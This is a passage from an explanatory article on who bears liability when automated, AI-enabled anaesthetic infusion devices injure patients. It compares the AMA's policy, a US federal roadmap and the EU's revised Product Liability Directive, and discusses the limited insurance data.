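In the bowel-surgery case, the policy would help an anaesthesiologist whose hospital required a device that turned out to be defective. It would offer much less protection if the team had ignored an alarm, because the dispute would be about whether they used sound judgement. The policy concerns physicians, so it might not protect the nurse anaesthetist, who was giving the anaesthetic while the anaesthesiologist was elsewhere. Manufacturers might also argue that a conventional controller, such as one with preset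 PID gains, is not AI.

The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability away from them. Its principle is still reasonable where a manufacturer knows how its software fails and the user cannot find out, but it is less convincing for faults that a clinician can see at the bedside. A rule that made the manufacturer pay for every overdose would weaken the clinician's incentive to watch the patient, and people already tend to monitor reliable machines less closely.

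Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor their systems' performance, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Anderson told Tanner that Utah is considering shared liability. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has bought malpractice insurance. An infusion manufacturer could do the same, although insurance would provide money for claims without settling who is at fault.

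The federal government has barely addressed liability for automated infusions. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025) invited comments on how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. The eight-page roadmap it published on 13 November 2026 devotes two sentences to liability, according to Loading Dose AI, and says that clearer pathways will "naturally lead to clearer ownership of liability".

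That prediction is doubtful, because a clear route to approval only establishes what evidence the FDA wants from a manufacturer. Courts would still have to decide how to divide the blame between a controller and the nurse beside it. If the route includes premarket approval, it may even protect the manufacturer from lawsuits and leave clinicians and hospitals as the only practical defendants.

Neither the AMA policy nor the roadmap creates legal duties, and the AMA can only lobby for legislation. Payment may change sooner than liability. Bettelheim (2026) points out in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* that guaranteed reimbursement could increase the adoption of AI-enabled devices. Hospitals may therefore buy them before legislators decide who pays for injuries.

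### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to update their national laws by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date, so devices already on the market by then remain under the old ones.

Under the directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Europe has had this principle since 1985. The revision makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale from software updates it controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

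The directive also makes technical cases easier to prove. If the bowel-surgery patient presented a plausible claim, a court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as design documents and device logs. If the manufacturer refused, the court would presume the device was defective. It could also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology made proof excessively difficult and the patient had shown that the defect or link was likely. The manufacturer could try to rebut these presumptions.

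American patients already have broad rights to obtain documents before a trial, so disclosure is a smaller difference than it seems. The presumptions and the effect of regulatory approval are larger differences. A European manufacturer cannot end a case just by showing that regulators allowed the device onto the market. But it can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes that defence.

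The directive leaves negligence by clinicians and hospitals to each country's own law. In the version of the case with an ignored alarm, a European court would still have to decide whether the nurse was negligent. The nurse's contribution to the injury would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, although the manufacturer might recover some of the money from the hospital. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

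### Court cases and insurance premiums

The recent American coverage of AI liability describes no lawsuit over automated infusions and no insurer that has changed its premiums because of them. This is weak evidence that the technology is legally safe, because hardly any hospitals use it and lawsuits can take years.

Insurers would need a great deal of data before they could base a discount on claims. At a rate of 4 claims a year per 100 anaesthesiologists, detecting a 10% reduction would take about 37,000 anaesthesiologist-years of practice with automation and as many without it. The United States has about 44,000 anaesthesiologists who treat patients, so half of them would have to use the technology for about 20 months while the other half did not. A reduction of 0.5%, the illustrative estimate above, would be practically impossible to detect.

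An insurer could offer a discount sooner if it believed automation reduced severe injuries or if it wanted to attract customers. Or it might charge more until it knew how courts would treat machine errors. Before buying a system, an anaesthesia group should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers injuries caused by automated dosing, whether it covers a supervisor who is in another room, and whether any promise to indemnify the manufacturer would affect the cover.
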